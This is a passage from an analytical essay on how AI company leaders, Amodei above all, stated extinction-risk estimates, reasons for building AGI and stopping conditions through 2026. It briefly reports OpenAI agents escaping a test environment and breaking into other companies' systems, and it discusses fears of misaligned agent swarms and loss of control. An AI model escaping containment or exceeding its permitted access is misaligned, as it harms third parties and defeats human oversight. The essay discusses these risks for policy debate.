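| Musk, March 2025 | "20% likely, maybe 10%" | Killer robots annihilate humanity (the senator's phrase) | 5 to 10 years | ControlAI |
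| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | ControlAI |

Amodei's first figure covered several routes to disaster, including model failures, misuse by people or states, conflict between them, and society failing to cope. A LessWrong commenter said he put the chance of ending civilisation at around 25%, but that was the top of his range, and the range was for a vaguer event than the end of civilisation.

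Someone might think AI has a 4% chance of causing extinction, a 9% chance of causing a devastating war or attack with survivors, and a 12% chance of producing a permanent dictatorship, with no overlap. This person could say 25% in Amodei's terms and 4% in Musk's. Amodei's figure therefore puts an upper limit on his estimate of extinction, but no lower limit. Although his number is higher than Musk's, he may well consider extinction much less likely than Musk does. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) nevertheless lists both men's figures as echoes of an Anthropic researcher's warning that AI could kill all humans.

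Missing time periods cause as much trouble. Even Musk's answer to the senator, the most specific he has given, leaves a wide range of annual risk. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, while a 20% risk over five years is more than 4% a year. At those rates, the total risk over 30 years would be 27% or 74%. Amodei changed his wording when he moved from a range to a single 25%, and 25% was within his original range, so the new number may not mean he had become more pessimistic.

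A public estimate may differ from what the speaker privately believes. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google in 2023, said in June 2024 that he put the existential threat above 50%, but had not been saying so because other people thought it was lower. Adjusting for other people's opinions is reasonable, but it means that a published figure may reflect the views of the speaker's circle as much as the speaker's own.

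### What the record lacks

Barnett's model statement begins by admitting the danger. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all said that AI could end or ruin civilisation. But most of them said it as individuals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic have said much like this in official text.

The quotes contain less about why leaders are building AGI anyway, and nearly all the reasons given concern benefits. Hassabis said in 2018 that he works on AI because he expects it to be the most beneficial thing ever to happen to humanity. Few of the quoted leaders give any of Barnett's four reasons, partly because the collectors were looking for warnings and would naturally cut the sentence that came after one.

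Amodei came closest to a counterfactual claim in 2017, four years before Anthropic existed. He said that not building AI was not an option, because he doubted that civilisation would survive another 100 or 200 years without it. He was comparing a world with AI to one that never builds it, not discussing whether one more company should join in or why it should hurry. None of the quoted leaders compared the risk of extinction with and without their own company.

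Several people have described conditions for stopping, none of them easy to check. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he expected OpenAI would need to pause at times "when we find something that we don't understand", but that he saw no reason yet to hold off training the next model. OpenAI wrote in a November 2025 post that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them", which leaves a company free to build them. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, gave the best condition in May 2024, when he said that if AGI arrived much sooner than expected, the company might want to slow training and deployment until it was fairly sure it could handle the system safely. Outsiders could have tried to check that if Schulman had said when he expected AGI and OpenAI had adopted the idea as policy.

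Anthropic had the firmest official policy. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) quotes its May 2025 scaling policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Unlike OpenAI's sentence, this covers training as well as release. Anthropic did not keep the commitment in that form. Reviewers for the institute's 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

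## How companies explained themselves in 2026

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants its AI models to behave and briefly explains why it builds them. Anthropic believes AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in human history, and calls building it anyway "a calculated bet" (quoted in Lawfare). "If powerful AI is coming regardless", it would rather have safety-focused companies at the frontier than leave it to less careful ones. This is Barnett's argument from careless rivals, and it justifies the bet only if powerful AI would come without Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't say how anyone would recognise that this condition was false, and its own models are part of the reason powerful AI is coming.

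Amodei wrote about the risks at much greater length that month in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he set out to map them and "begin making a battle plan to defeat them". He feared biological attacks with millions of casualties, and also covered the danger of AI taking control, which he called "autonomy risks". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he also listed AI companies as a risk, and described a trap in which AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation can hardly impose restraints on it. If he is right about the trap, outsiders should be wary of any stopping condition that a company judges for itself. The next month Anthropic dropped the core pledge of its scaling policy, according to Frontier Voices' *Competition*.

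### The July statement

In June, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. A week later, employees of several companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier".

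The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". No company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

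The list of signatories to *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 entries when akrolsmir (2026) copied it on the first day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Simon Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 on 2 August. In 2025, a Google DeepMind researcher said they would be shocked to see 50 people at one company call for a ban. These numbers don't refute that guess, because a ban is a much stronger demand than the one in *Pacing the Frontier*. Almost a quarter of the early signatories stayed anonymous even for this mild request.

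Amodei signed the statement, as did Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces OpenAI's three-sentence endorsement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. OpenAI wrote that its mission is to make sure powerful AI benefits everyone. It added that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement", and that it hoped to contribute to the necessary tools.

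OpenAI's endorsement contains very little of what Barnett asked for. OpenAI does not mention extinction, gives the benefits as its only reason for building AGI, and makes no claim about whether the world is safer with OpenAI in it. The closest it comes to a stopping condition is acceleration "so high" that the world must act, but it does not specify how high that is or promise anything about what it would do by itself.

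Nate Soares of MIRI thought the employees had understated the danger too. They began by saying that a better future is "not guaranteed", although experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20% or above 90%. He wrote that engineers with comparable doubts about a bridge would not open with the better commutes it might bring. He also thought the phrase "emerging risks" let the public imagine incidents like July's while signatories had in mind machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it, because a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures. The extinction statement of 2023 involved the same trade-off. The July statement showed that over a thousand insiders wanted the option of slowing down, but not how likely any of them thought extinction was.

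### Coxon and Hubinger

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he said their safety work was inadequate under such competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also said that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

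Coxon also wrote that executives choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes this and a post by Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, saying that more senior employees are generally more worried. These are two people's impressions, but if they are right, leaders' public remarks understate what they believe.

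Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence, and that it was not obvious the company was heading towards one.

Hubinger's estimate is much more useful than most of the earlier ones because he specified an event and a period. It is still only a minimum, so it could mean 11% or 60%. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reports that he considered current risks low and that the figure applies to a future without proper safeguards. That condition would make it a different estimate, and it does not appear in the post that VandeHei and Allen quote. Hubinger gave the number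 as his own view, though his "we" about having no plan is harder to read as a private opinion. He did not say whether Anthropic's existence raises or lowers the risk.

*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Coxon's post passed 150 million views within days. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate" (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). Paul Christiano had long expected AI to develop gradually enough to be made safe. As he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, he wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warnings as a doom loop. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, called senators to a briefing. Axios found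 that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible public relations blunder or calculated "fear marketing".

### Amodei's September essay and the replies

Four days after the resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or hand it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast would be reckless. Two developments had convinced him that AI companies must slow down. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the July break-in had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that worse would follow if AI grew more powerful without guardrails.

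Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, that companies in democracies coordinate on standards and limits, and that their governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to letting in the evaluators. Outsiders can check whether it keeps that commitment. The arrangement resembles Greenblatt's idea of a third party examining the company's internal evidence. But evaluators can hold a company to its stopping condition only if the company has written one down.

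Altman replied that companies should start coordinating without waiting for legislation. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) quotes him as saying that pacing doesn't mean stopping, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be." This goes further than OpenAI's July endorsement, which said pacing would be needed at some point in the future, but it still doesn't set a threshold or explain why OpenAI is building AGI. Elon Musk, whose AI business is now part of SpaceX, also responded favourably.

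### What Anthropic told investors

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in late October, it warned in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The section on risks is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

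This admission is official, and investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. But companies list almost every conceivable danger in these documents, because they can be sued for leaving one out. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary problem. He thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

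In the filing, Mowshowitz found a commercial reason for building AGI. By his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had told the public that the same process "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". The two positions can be reconciled, since Amodei later said he opposed only AI that builds its successors with no human involvement, not AI that helps with research. Still, the business plan would probably surprise someone who had read only the essay.

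### The November essay against Barnett's four parts

Amodei came closest to the model statement on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

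Amodei admits less danger than Hubinger does. In the part of the essay that explains why Anthropic exists, he mentions serious risks and losing control of a model, but not extinction. He also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on what people do, and that the right choices can make it very small.

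Amodei is right that the probability isn't fixed, but that is no reason to withhold an estimate. A surgeon's skill affects whether a patient survives, and the patient can still ask how often that surgeon's patients die. His 2025 estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" presumably allowed for the choices he expected people to make. If the right choices would make the risk very small, most of that 25% comes from his expectation that companies and governments will choose badly. The public would benefit from knowing which bad choices he expects, and whether he expects Anthropic to make any of them.

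Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful work can make AI safe. Eli Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, raises a more specific objection in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so slowing down at home would not be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, seek an international deal, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Amodei cites authoritarian rivals as a reason to keep going, while Lifland would first find out whether they are willing to stop.

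The three reasons Amodei gives are arguments against a general pause. They don't explain why Anthropic in particular should be building, since a single company can stop even if a worldwide pause is infeasible. He justifies Anthropic's own work with the "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and competition pushes other companies to adopt them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practices made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in those practices.

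Amodei argues that, through this mechanism, Anthropic could make AI less dangerous overall than it would be without the company. This counterfactual claim is clearer than any of the earlier quotations from company leaders. It also avoids a weakness of the argument from careless rivals, because the company doesn't have to build AGI first. In the invented example where rivals would build AGI with a 20% risk of extinction, a company with no chance of getting there first would still cut the risk to 18% if its example made them that much safer.

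Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field, which raises the same number. He says Anthropic's record validates the strategy on the whole, but doesn't estimate either effect. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws its competitors into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence, and that the practices are still woefully inadequate. He also notes Amodei's admission that the Race to the Top works from behind, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic could follow the leaders, keeping some of the benefit while causing less acceleration. Amodei would need to show that the extra influence from leading is worth the extra speed. Outsiders could start to judge this if he listed which practices rivals had copied, when they copied them, and what they had done before.

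His stopping condition is a change of belief, but outsiders cannot observe what he believes or tell what evidence would change his mind. A disaster would show that somebody had built AI unsafely, not that building it safely is impossible. The July break-in persuaded Amodei to slow down, but not to stop. Hubinger's admission that there is no plan is also compatible with Amodei's belief, because something can be possible even if nobody knows how to do it. Anthropic could therefore fail to solve the problem for years without meeting its condition for stopping. A better promise would be "We will stop if we have no method that outside experts accept by the time our models reach a certain ability", since an outsider could tell if the company broke it.

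The condition also depends on only one of Amodei's three reasons. He doesn't say that Anthropic would stop if China agreed to a verifiable halt, and the benefits would presumably remain a reason to continue. Barnett's draft, by contrast, included a promise to stop if the situation that justified building went away.

Anthropic's plans for slowing down were much easier to check than its reasons for building AGI. The company said it would try waiting 14 days before using a more capable new model to improve future ones, and would delay a training run by six weeks. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. He estimates that the six-week delay would postpone it by two or three days, because other research would continue. Both estimates come from his group's model and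 are uncertain. He could make them because Anthropic had specified what it would do.

### Marketing, regulation and who decides

Critics suspected the warnings were a sales pitch. Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) describes three versions of the charge. Companies may want customers to think that AI able to kill everyone must be good at office work, to distract the public from present harms, or to bring about rules only a few large firms can meet.

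Alexander replies that independent experts are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. He also shows that company leaders had these fears before they had companies to promote. Amodei was discussing the destruction of humanity by superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology, and by 2017 he was publicly worrying about an arms race. Coxon's departure is also hard for the cynics to explain, since he told Axios that he had left two months before his shares in Anthropic would vest.

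This is good evidence that the fear is sincere. Companies may still profit from it, because a chief executive can believe a warning and also notice that it helps the company. The charge about regulation is the most serious, and people can test it by looking at which rules a company supports. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) says that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make its rivals do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. But in November Amodei opposed weakening AI companies' liability for the harm they cause in any way, and wanted states to be free to pass stricter safety laws. Neither position is an obvious choice for a company that wants regulation to protect it.

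Karpf grants that Amodei is sincere, but argues that believing his own warnings does not entitle him to decide how fast everyone else should go. Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares. He also doubts that the embedded evaluators will work. Supervisors inside banks are backed by a government, whereas these evaluators depend on Anthropic's goodwill, earn a fraction of what its staff do, and may end up applying for jobs there.

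Amodei's later proposals partly answer Karpf's objection. In November he called for a law that would require evaluators at every leading company and let the government block both the training and the release of a model. But until such a law exists, Anthropic decides how much its evaluators see and whether its stopping condition has been met. Karpf's objection is therefore a reason not to rely on a company's explanation. Legislators who want to take the decision away from companies still have reason to ask for one, because they need to know what the companies expect to happen.

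### What candour cost Anthropic

Anthropic lost the federal government as a customer in 2026 after it refused to let the military use Claude without restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, as the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* both report. According to the Examiner article, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and government lawyers called the company an "unacceptable risk to national security". This happened months before Coxon and Hubinger spoke. It shows that a company can lose business by refusing a government's demands, but it provides little evidence about the effects of admitting to a risk of extinction.

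Investors do not seem to have minded Hubinger's warning much. Anthropic was worth nearly $1 trillion before its share sale, more than OpenAI, and in September Axios reported that the sale could value it at $2 trillion. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* suggested that Hubinger's post might complicate the sale, but the company filed its prospectus seven weeks later. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz, but Hubinger posted with only three weeks of that quarter left, so his warning can explain little of the slowdown.

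Regulators also did not single Anthropic out for its honesty, though one of Barnett's commenters had feared they might. Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence no matter who built it, and Amodei says a White House accord encouraged steps like embedded evaluators across the industry.

None of this shows that candour did Anthropic no harm. The company had some of the best models available, and might have been worth even more if its staff had kept quiet. Its high valuation also fits the cynics' view that frightening people is good advertising. Candour may have helped Anthropic recruit, since Amodei says many people joined because of the company's responsible practices. If openness about risk is one of those practices, other companies have a selfish reason to copy it.
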